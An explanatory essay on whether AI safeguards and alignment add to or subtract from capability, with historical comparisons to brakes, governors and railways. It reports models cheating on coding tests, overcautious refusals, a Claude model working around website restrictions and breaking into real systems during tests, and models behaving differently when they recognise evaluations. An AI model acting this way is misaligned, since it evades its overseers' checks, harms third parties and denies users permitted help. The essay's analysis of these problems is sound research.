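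General training in good character does not seem to prevent cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained an open OpenAI model to follow a set of rules or values, then gave it coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They tested it on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating, and it still cheated. Neither study trained models specifically against cheating and then measured how useful their programs became, so the double benefit remains a reasonable prediction.

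Honesty also has practical value when a model is unsure of an answer. Greater capability alone does not seem to make models candid about uncertainty, since Ren and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's accuracy and its calibration, or how well its confidence matches that accuracy. Chat models' calibration errors were about 11.5 per cent larger on average than those of base models. But training can also help: when Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT and GPT-3 to answer "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT was better at holding back instead of confidently stating something false.

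Whether a model guesses or declines to answer matters a good deal to users. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the other 40 and declines to answer the rest, it gives 24 wrong answers, which is 29 per cent of its answers. If the second guesses wrongly on only 5 per cent of the other 40, about 3 per cent of its answers are wrong. Both models get the same number right, but a user has to check the first one's answers far more carefully.

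How often a model guesses probably depends on how its developer scores it. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing pays whenever the chance of being right is above

*c*/(1 + *c*)

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, with no penalty for errors, any guess that might be right raises a model's expected score. If an error loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and if an error loses three points, the threshold is 75 per cent. A developer who measures only the number of right answers therefore trains a model to guess, however capable it becomes.

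Developers can also overdo the correction. OpenAI told its contractors in 2022 to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT too cautious. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

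## Refusal training, filters and release limits, where AI safeguards cost capability

Refusal training, filters and release limits all withhold something that an AI model could otherwise do for its users. Training a model on blunt refusals can ruin its reasoning, though gentler methods do much less damage. Filters that run alongside a model now add only about 1 per cent to the computing it needs, but they can block many harmless requests from biologists and security workers. These safeguards amplify AI only if a company or government would otherwise have kept a model from the public, as was probably the case with one major release in 2026.

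*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) calls filtering and refusal "inherently subtractive" because both concern only what a model should not do. It also credits safety work with increasing the use of AI around the world. Both claims can be true, because a safeguard that improves none of a model's answers may still make a company willing to release the model or a customer willing to buy it.

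### What refusal training does to reasoning

In refusal training, developers show a model harmful questions paired with refusals until it refuses similar questions. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested the effect on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained the open model s1.1-32B on five passes through 1,000 examples. One version used short, fixed thoughts followed by an immediate refusal, while the other used examples from the SafeChain dataset, which reason at length before refusing.

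They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions:

| Stage of training | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
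| With short refusals added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the model's score by 7 points. Short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the score by 31 points, leaving it 8 points below where it had been before the model was trained to reason. The additional reduction in harmful answers therefore took away another 24 points, more than three times the loss from SafeChain.

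These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would accept. The safety examples contained only harmful questions, so they did not reinforce long reasoning on ordinary ones. The training with short refusals took about ten minutes on eight chips. OpenAI had already shown with InstructGPT that mixing ordinary text into alignment training recovers most of the lost ability.

The loss also varied between models. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by only 1 point, though the model's share of harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled DeepSeek32B's existing reasoning. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

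### Attempts to reduce the loss

The creators of SafeChain had reported that their data could improve reasoning on some tests, which Huang and colleagues' results contradict. Later researchers have mostly accepted that the loss is real and tried to shrink it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as

tax = max(0, *J*(before) − *J*(after))

where *J* is the model's reasoning score. For s1.1-32B with SafeChain the tax is 63.4 − 56.3 = 7.1 points. The method first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked. Its aim is to make the model safer without lowering its general capability.

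*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, including one that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest for safety. Another study found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability. That seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' results, in which the shortest examples did the most damage. But those examples all repeated one fixed thought, and the repetition may have done more harm than the brevity.

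*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that such methods reduce the loss of capability but still leave a slight one. This fits the small remaining loss that Kim and colleagues found in an ordinary chat model.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning can help safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. The study attributes their safety to their ability to reflect on a request before answering. But developers differ in how much safety training they do, so reasoning itself may not be what made these models safer. Still, the ranking shows that a model can reason well and refuse reliably, which would be surprising if the trade-off Huang and colleagues found applied to every training method.

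### Capability training can undo alignment

A developer can face the same trade-off without adding any new safeguard. Huang and colleagues found that training the model to reason unintentionally raised its rate of harmful answers from 17 to 60 per cent. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied this kind of side effect in *Selective Generalization* (2025). Earlier research had shown that training a model only on insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

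Azarbal and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between gaining capability and keeping alignment. Mixing examples of good behaviour into the training data was not enough to prevent misalignment. A simple penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in RLHF, worked better than more sophisticated methods. It applies only to the model's answers to a set of alignment questions. In outline, training minimises

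*L* + *β* × *D*

where *L* is the model's error on the new task, *D* measures how far its answers to the alignment questions have moved, and *β* again sets the strength of the penalty.

*D* is usually measured by KL divergence, which penalises large changes much more than small ones. Suppose the original model refuses a dangerous request 95 per cent of the time. If we count only whether it refuses, a fall to 90 per cent gives a *D* of about 0.017, while a fall to 60 per cent gives 0.33, about twenty times as much. A developer who sets *β* high keeps more of the original behaviour but may have to give up some of the new skill, which in this case is the alignment tax.

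### Filters that screen prompts and answers

A filter, or *classifier*, is a smaller AI system that checks what users ask a model and what the model answers. Because it leaves the main model unchanged, it can't damage the model's reasoning the way refusal training can. But it uses extra computing power and can decline harmless requests, a problem called *over-refusal*.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. The company writes a list of rules, called a constitution, about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. An AI system generates many examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trains filters on them. In the first version, one filter checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model produced it.

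*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, this increase was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

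The successor is much cheaper because it does most of the checking with numbers that the main model has already computed. As a model writes, it produces internal signals that can reveal whether a conversation is heading somewhere harmful. A simple *probe* reads these signals in every conversation and sends about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a more expensive filter for a closer look. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared it with earlier designs:

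| Design | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an expensive filter | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

If the first version added 23.7 per cent to computing costs, 3.5 per cent of that is about 0.8 per cent, which agrees with the roughly 1 per cent reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Protection also improved, although the last bypass figure is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts.

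Over-refusal fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87 per cent drop by comparing 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. But Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design at 0.073 per cent on real traffic, which makes the drop only about a third. Two of the other designs refused fewer requests than the one Anthropic chose, so the company accepted a few more refusals in exchange for lower cost and better protection.

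### Biologists and security workers

A filter with a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent stops one request in 2,000. Most of the requests it stops are probably harmless, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter catches it. The filter stops 50 requests in every 100,000, so the other 49 are harmless.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show whose requests are refused. If working chemists and biologists sent one request in 1,000 and received all the refusals, the filter would block half of their requests. Refusals are unlikely to be that concentrated, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did.

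Anthropic made its filters far stricter for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the filters sent requests about certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters also covered *distillation*, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. They sent requests to the older model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Users still got an answer in these cases, so they lost less than they would have from a refusal.

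*Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 deliberately gave worse answers to people who asked for help building the most advanced AI. This limited AI researchers, who might otherwise have used the model to make other models more capable.

The safeguards on Fable 5 restricted biologists the most. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including many about everyday health. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. For example, researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

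An update in August cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. If so, most of the biology requests it redirected at launch were harmless by its own standard. The filter continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic has since introduced a programme that gives verified life scientists access to some of its models with looser filters.

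Security workers had a similar problem, because repairing software and attacking it both start with finding a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### Whether the filters made the release possible

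If Anthropic would otherwise have released nothing, the safeguards gave users access to more capability, even though they restricted the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reports the company's argument that only this level of caution could justify a wider release. According to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

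A simple calculation shows when a crude filter is better than waiting. Suppose that the filter removes a fraction *f* of the model's value to users, that the model stays useful for *T* weeks before a better one replaces it, and that the alternative is to wait *w* weeks for a filter that removes nothing. The early release gives users more in total if

*f* × *T* < *w*

If the filter removes 1 per cent of the model's value and the model stays useful for 26 weeks, releasing early with the filter is better whenever it saves more than about two days. Even if the filter removes 5 per cent, the early release only has to save about nine days.

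The biologists' loss also depends on the alternative. Compared with an unfiltered release, they lost access to a better model in their field. But they were no worse off than if Anthropic had withheld the model, because they would have had to use the older one either way.

Anthropic has an interest in presenting its filters as the reason for a release, but its behaviour supports the claim. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public. On the day it launched Fable 5, it also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Everyone could use Fable 5, which had strong filters, but only a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos 5.

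This is unusually good evidence of amplification, because the two versions differed mainly in their safeguards and the filtered one reached far more people. But it only shows how one cautious company behaves. A company that cared less about misuse might have released the unfiltered version to everybody, in which case the same filters would have limited the technology without widening its release.

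### Government limits on releases in June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government applied export controls to both new models. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only routine security work, which several weaker models could also do.

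To get the model back, Anthropic trained another filter. It blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. Bove (2026) calls this "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Days later, some users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The stricter filter may have given them that impression by sending more coding requests to the older model.

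The new filter therefore made Fable 5 slightly less useful than it had been on 9 June, but far more useful than during the withdrawal, when nobody could use it. It is less certain that the filter itself persuaded the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a more sceptical view, that officials were not very worried about the model and wanted to punish a company they had been feuding with over military uses of AI. If that is right, a better filter in June might not have prevented the withdrawal.

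OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a clearer case of constraint. The company had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. "Bad news," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July. Unless the preview revealed a danger that OpenAI had missed, the 12-day delay did not benefit most users. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), which warns that the new limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

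Delays of 12 and 19 days are probably too short to have that effect by themselves. Uncertainty about the rules could have a larger effect. An executive order of 2 June disclaimed any intent to create a licensing system, yet within four weeks the government restricted models from two leading companies. In August it reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

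A developer that doesn't know what officials will require may add filters it doesn't need, or finish a model and then have to change its safeguards. American reactor builders faced a similar problem when rules changed during construction. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Such regulation would at least let companies plan.

### Losing access to the live web

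The capability losses described so far came from safeguards, but unreliable alignment can also reduce what people can do with a model. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

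Developers need tests on real websites to find out how well a model can work online. They can build imitation websites instead, but these may leave out the broken pages, unexpected changes and confusing forms that make real ones difficult. The model could still use the web as well as before, but Anthropic could no longer safely let it do so in these tests, which reduced its usable capability.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another protection, a filter that checks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The filter blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Like over-refusal, a false alarm therefore stops legitimate work, in this case a test.

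Here better alignment would amplify the technology, as the saying about brakes predicts, because a model that stopped at a restriction could safely go back online. But a modest improvement might not be enough. Suppose that Anthropic runs 50,000 tests and one in 1,000 leads to an unwanted action on somebody's website, for a total of 50 incidents. Halving the rate would still leave 25, and Anthropic might reasonably keep the model offline. Much of the gain in usable capability would come only when the model became reliable enough to reconnect.

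## Whether the historical pattern carries over to AI alignment

History only weakly supports the prediction that alignment will make AI more capable. The best-known safety controls are an unrepresentative sample, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. It is also harder to confirm that an AI model is well aligned than that an engine is running at the right speed. Some researchers think making AI more capable sooner would be dangerous even if the prediction is right.

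### The controls people remember

A *selection effect* is a bias that arises when the cases we remember are not a fair sample of all cases. A list of famous safety devices will mostly contain the ones that users kept, such as car brakes, which are well known because every car has them. Few people know that Cincinnati once voted on a speed governor for every car, or that American railways removed the automatic train stops of the 1920s.

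Selective memory can make safety controls seem much more likely to amplify a technology than they are. Suppose that 30 of every 100 controls amplify their technology and the other 70 constrain it. If people remember 90 per cent of the amplifying controls but only 20 per cent of the constraining ones, they remember 27 amplifying controls and 14 constraining ones. Amplifying controls then make up about two-thirds of the controls they remember, compared with 30 per cent of all controls.

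Whole technologies also disappear, which can bias the record in either direction. If a rule makes a technology too expensive to survive, no industry remains to complain about the rule, and people underestimate how much controls constrain technologies. But a technology may also fail because nobody invents a good control for it, and then people underestimate how much controls help. High-voltage DC networks were close to failing this way for decades because they lacked a good breaker. If engineers had given up on them, few people would now cite them as an example of a technology held back by a missing control.

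Owners also buy some controls by choice and others only when forced to. Mill owners bought governors because steady engines were more profitable, while the big freight railways didn't install positive train control until Congress required it. Voluntary controls will therefore tend to look as if they amplified a technology, and compulsory ones will tend to look like burdens, even where the compulsory ones do more good for workers and neighbours.

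### What would have happened otherwise

Schumpeter, whose remark about brakes started the saying, saw how hard it is to know what a restriction achieved. He argued that in a depression, agreements between firms might produce more growth in the end than an "uncontrolled onward rush" full of catastrophes. A critic could reply that the catastrophes would happen anyway. Schumpeter answered that we have "a very imperfect idea of what might have happened" if nothing had restrained the firms. Without that knowledge, the critic cannot refute his thesis, but he cannot prove it either.

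His advice to judge an industry over decades is sensible for a control whose benefits take years to appear, but a longer period also leaves more time for other things to change. While American railways were fitting air brakes, they also bought steel rails, stronger locomotives and larger cars.

The most famous attempt to calculate a counterfactual of this kind is Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), which covers American railways as a whole. Most historians had considered railways indispensable to the country's growth. Fogel concluded that without them, Americans would not have reached the average income of 1 January 1890 until 31 March that year. The economic historian Lance Davis explains in a review of the book how Fogel reached this result.

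Fogel estimated the *social saving*, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods without railways. For trade between regions, he looked at wheat, corn, beef and pork on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes between western and eastern cities. He compared rail rates with water rates, then added costs that the water rates left out, such as lost cargoes, slower delivery and canals that froze in winter. The saving came to 0.6 per cent of national output. For trade within regions, he mainly estimated the value of farmland that would have been too far from water to be worth cultivating, and arrived at another 2.1 per cent. If people had built more canals and better roads instead, the second figure would have fallen to 1.0 per cent.

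Later economists have found larger effects. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in an article also called *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent, but this amounts to a loss of only 3.2 per cent for the economy as a whole, close to Fogel's result.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, make a more damaging criticism of Fogel's method, which assumes that the rest of the economy was already using the right amount of labour and materials. In their census data, factories spent only about 80 cents on labour, materials and capital for every dollar of revenue. On their assumptions, another dollar of inputs would have produced about $1.25 of output, so factories were smaller than they should have been. Railways encouraged them to expand, and this gain does not appear in a calculation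 of transport costs. Railways may also have allowed the country to support more people, many of them immigrants.

| Estimate for 1890 | Main assumption | Loss without railways |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | The same goods travel by water and wagon | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Farmland loses value as markets become harder to reach | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, with Fogel's transport costs added | Factories shrink, population stays the same | 8.2% |
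| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Factories shrink, population falls until workers are as well off as before | 27% |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, mostly because the economists disagree about what would have stayed the same. Records are far better for railways than for most safety devices, so estimates for a single device deserve even less confidence.

The criticism also applies to the air brake. Fishlow's estimate that brakes and couplers saved $77 million in 1910 assumes that railways would have carried the same traffic without them. If cheaper freight helped factories expand, the true benefit was larger. But steel rails, locomotives and bigger cars made freight cheaper too. If correcting for this growth raised all the savings in the same proportion, brakes and couplers would still account for about 6 per cent of the total.

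### Labels chosen in hindsight

People sometimes classify a device as a safety control only after it has succeeded. Some writers on AI say that the Wright brothers worked out how to steer an aeroplane while their rivals fitted engines and crashed, and conclude that AI researchers should also learn to steer first. A commenter on Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) calls this history "very revisionist". According to the commenter, the brothers mostly worked on making better gliders. They found that much of the published advice on aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own data, and solved the steering problem quickly once they had a glider good enough to steer.

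Steering is both a safety feature and part of what makes an aeroplane useful. If every such part counts as a safety control, the saying about brakes becomes true by definition, because no machine works without its essential parts. A better rule is to classify a device by what its inventors and buyers said it was for before anyone knew how well it would work. By this rule, RLHF counts as a safety control, because OpenAI's researchers presented it as alignment work before it became a commercial success.

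A fair sample would start from a list drawn up before the results were known, such as every safety device patented in one year or every order from one regulator. Researchers would follow all of them, including those that voters rejected, owners ignored or governments repealed. They would compare places that had each control with similar places that did not, and decide in advance whose gains and losses to count. They would also count ten books that repeat one experiment as one piece of evidence, which historians of the horse collar failed to do.

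Estimating how often safety controls amplify their technologies would require a large random sample. If five of seven randomly chosen controls amplified their technology, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would be 29 to 96 per cent. If 71 of 100 did, it would narrow to about 61 to 80 per cent. A handful of famous devices that nobody chose at random can serve as examples of how a control might amplify AI, but not as evidence of how likely it is to do so.

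### Why alignment is harder to check than speed

A governor has one target, and anyone can check whether the governor meets it. A mill owner who wants 60 turns a minute can count them. When Porter's governor failed, he could measure the ridges it left in the stone. People may disagree about the right speed, as they did in Cincinnati, but they can use a speedometer to check whether a car has kept to a given speed.

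People disagree about both the target of alignment and how to measure it. Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026) describes a proposal by two ethics researchers to add a third category, *debatable alignment*, to alignment and misalignment. The strict biology filter on Claude Fable 5 could be an example, since it looks like a sensible precaution to someone worried about biological weapons and a defect to someone developing a drug.

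No single instrument measures alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Each has weaknesses. For example, a model can tell when it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and may behave differently as a result.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *m* of real tasks, but recognises a fraction *a* of tests and always behaves well in those. The testers will then measure a rate of

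*m* × (1 − *a*)

If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, testers will find one failure in 10,000 tests. More tests of the same kind will only measure the wrong rate more precisely. In March 2026, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, disagreed with Anthropic mainly on this point, because awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 did not have this problem, since an inspector's presence doesn't change how much pressure a boiler can hold. Traders who sell before a trading halt are a closer comparison, because they change their behaviour in response to the safeguard.

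Alignment failures can also go unnoticed for months. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of records. The company noticed them in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth case from January. It then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that one of its safeguards, a filter for chemical and biological risks, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed at the time.

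Older safety devices could also fail unnoticed. Miners carried lamps with damaged gauze, and the Chicago and North Western Railway discovered that its train control was faulty when two trains collided. The contrast with AI alignment is therefore sharpest for the governor and much weaker for other historical controls. But inspectors could find most mechanical faults by looking closely, whereas nobody yet knows how to inspect a large model and be sure what it will do.

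### Alignment as part of the product

Defenders of the analogy can reply that customers buy alignment just as cotton spinners bought steadiness. A company that pays for a coding model wants it to follow instructions, leave unrelated files alone and report honestly whether the program works. A developer who improves these behaviors has a better product to sell. The success of RLHF supports this reply.

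However, customers can reward a developer only for fixing faults they notice. Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 tasks a year. If the model ignores an instruction once in 100 tasks, the company sees 100 failures a year and may switch to a competitor. If the model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, the company can expect to see one disaster a century. Across 1,000 such customers, though, the developer's model would cause about ten disasters a year. Factory owners were in a similar position with boilers, since few of them ever saw one explode.

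Satisfied customers are therefore poor evidence that alignment is preventing rare and serious harm. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The best outside review available is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

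The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's own argument also depends partly on its models' limited capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without being caught. The report lists as one of its limitations that capabilities could change suddenly in larger models.

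Low risk from current AI models does not show that safety controls would work on more capable ones, just as a slow car's safety record does not show that its brakes would work at high speed. AI models are becoming more capable. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report. Also in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

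### Learning from failure

Engineers improved the older controls by watching them fail. Westinghouse redesigned his brake after the Burlington trials, and Davy revised his advice after Buddle made a lamp ignite gas. Some alignment researchers expect to work the same way. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve safeguards step by step as models advance. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still recover.

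But Leike also says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Similarly, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), his colleague Evan Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

Soares doubts that step-by-step improvement will keep working once a model could seize power. He imagines testing Bob as dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well in the town because his neighbours can still stop him, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, such a model would face choices that no safe test can offer, and researchers would have to rely on a new theory working the first time.

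Every control in the history of brakes and boilers depended on somebody surviving the accidents and fixing the design. That history is therefore a reasonable guide to AI alignment if AI systems become more powerful gradually and people keep the ability to correct them, but a poor one if a single failure could be irreversible.

### Whether more capable AI would be a good thing

The saying about brakes assumes that people want to go faster. In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this is the problem with alignment research. He expects the inside of an AI system to be a mess of coincidences and shortcuts. He thinks researchers have to untangle that mess before they can aim the system properly, and that as they do, they will also see what makes it slow and error-prone, and somebody will fix it. He guesses that the first big gains in capability will come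 before those in alignment.

The argument can be put as a race. Let *M* be how much more capable AI can become before it is dangerous without better alignment, and *R* the years of alignment research still needed. Other work adds capability at a rate *g* per year, and alignment research adds a further *s*. The research is finished in time if

*R* × (*g* + *s*) < *M*

If *M* is 10, *R* is 8 and *g* is 1, alignment research that adds no capability finishes in time, since 8 is less than 10. If *s* is 0.5, AI gains 12 units of capability before the research is done, which is more than *M*, so the research finishes too late. If *s* is 0.1, AI gains 8.8 units and the research still finishes in time. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on how large *s* is compared with *g*, which he does not measure.

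Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the effect had been small in that case. He reasoned that developers could have got much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that others would soon have adopted RLHF anyway. He also thought holding it back would have hidden what models could do and made later progress more abrupt. On balance, he judged that the work had helped, partly because researchers needed a simple method before they could study harder problems.

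Christiano was assessing his own work, but his argument is compatible with the large gains OpenAI measured. If a method makes models much more useful but someone else would have invented it six months later, its inventors sped up progress by six months at most. A technique can therefore greatly amplify a technology even if its inventors accelerated progress only slightly.

Soares could also answer that RLHF is the wrong test of his argument. He was writing about research that explains how models work, and he dismisses training a model to avoid "bad words" as superficial. The filters Anthropic runs alongside its models are another form of safety work that adds almost nothing to capability. His argument is strongest for research that improves understanding, which is also the kind he thinks alignment needs.

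*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, November 2026) summarises both sides of a continuing disagreement about *prosaic alignment*, the work of aligning models with methods like those in use today. Critics say that this work speeds companies up, because they need alignment before they can release a model, and that the methods will probably fail on much more intelligent systems. They also say that it may prevent a minor disaster that would have persuaded people to pause. Supporters say that it lets people safely use models a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that those models can then help with alignment research.

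The critics' case depends on what companies would do with a model they could not align. In *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), Halberstadt predicts that companies would not slow down, because too much money is at stake, and would use superficial fixes that later fail disastrously. Anthropic's decision to cut off live web access in its own tests suggests that a company will sometimes accept a restriction, though giving up a kind of test is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

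Halberstadt also says that AI aligned only by current methods has solved the Riemann hypothesis without causing too much harm, and hopes that a successor could solve alignment. One weakness of this comparison is that mathematicians can check every step of a proof, while Soares expects people to find it very hard to tell a real solution to alignment from a false one.

### What competition will accept

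AE Studio responds to worries about speed by arguing that companies in a race will adopt only the safety methods that benefit them, so it looks for methods that also add capability. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, agrees about the competitive pressure, writing that it pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

Companies do sometimes accept losses for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of safety measures that he says were costly to the company, including its strict biology filters, the delay of its Mythos model and its support for a California AI law. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases.

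Governments can also change what is profitable, as Congress did when it made air brakes compulsory. Private profit can be a very poor guide to what benefits society. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that American railways returned 48 per cent a year to society on the money invested in them, of which the railways captured only 7 per cent. Competition may reject a safety method that is well worth its cost if the benefits go mostly to other people. AE Studio's argument is a good reason to look for profitable safety methods, but it doesn't show that they will be enough.

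### The ability to stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the image of brakes more literally. He uses "building the brakes" to mean making it possible to slow or stop AI development if safety requires it. Making AI safe takes time, and researchers will eventually fail if each generation of models arrives before they know how to control it. He thinks the case for having this option is strong, even for people who don't want to use it yet.

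Carlsmith argues that the usual objection, that no country will slow down while its rivals race ahead, need not hold if the danger is great enough. In his example, rushing to build superintelligence carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction if your country builds it first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 per cent.

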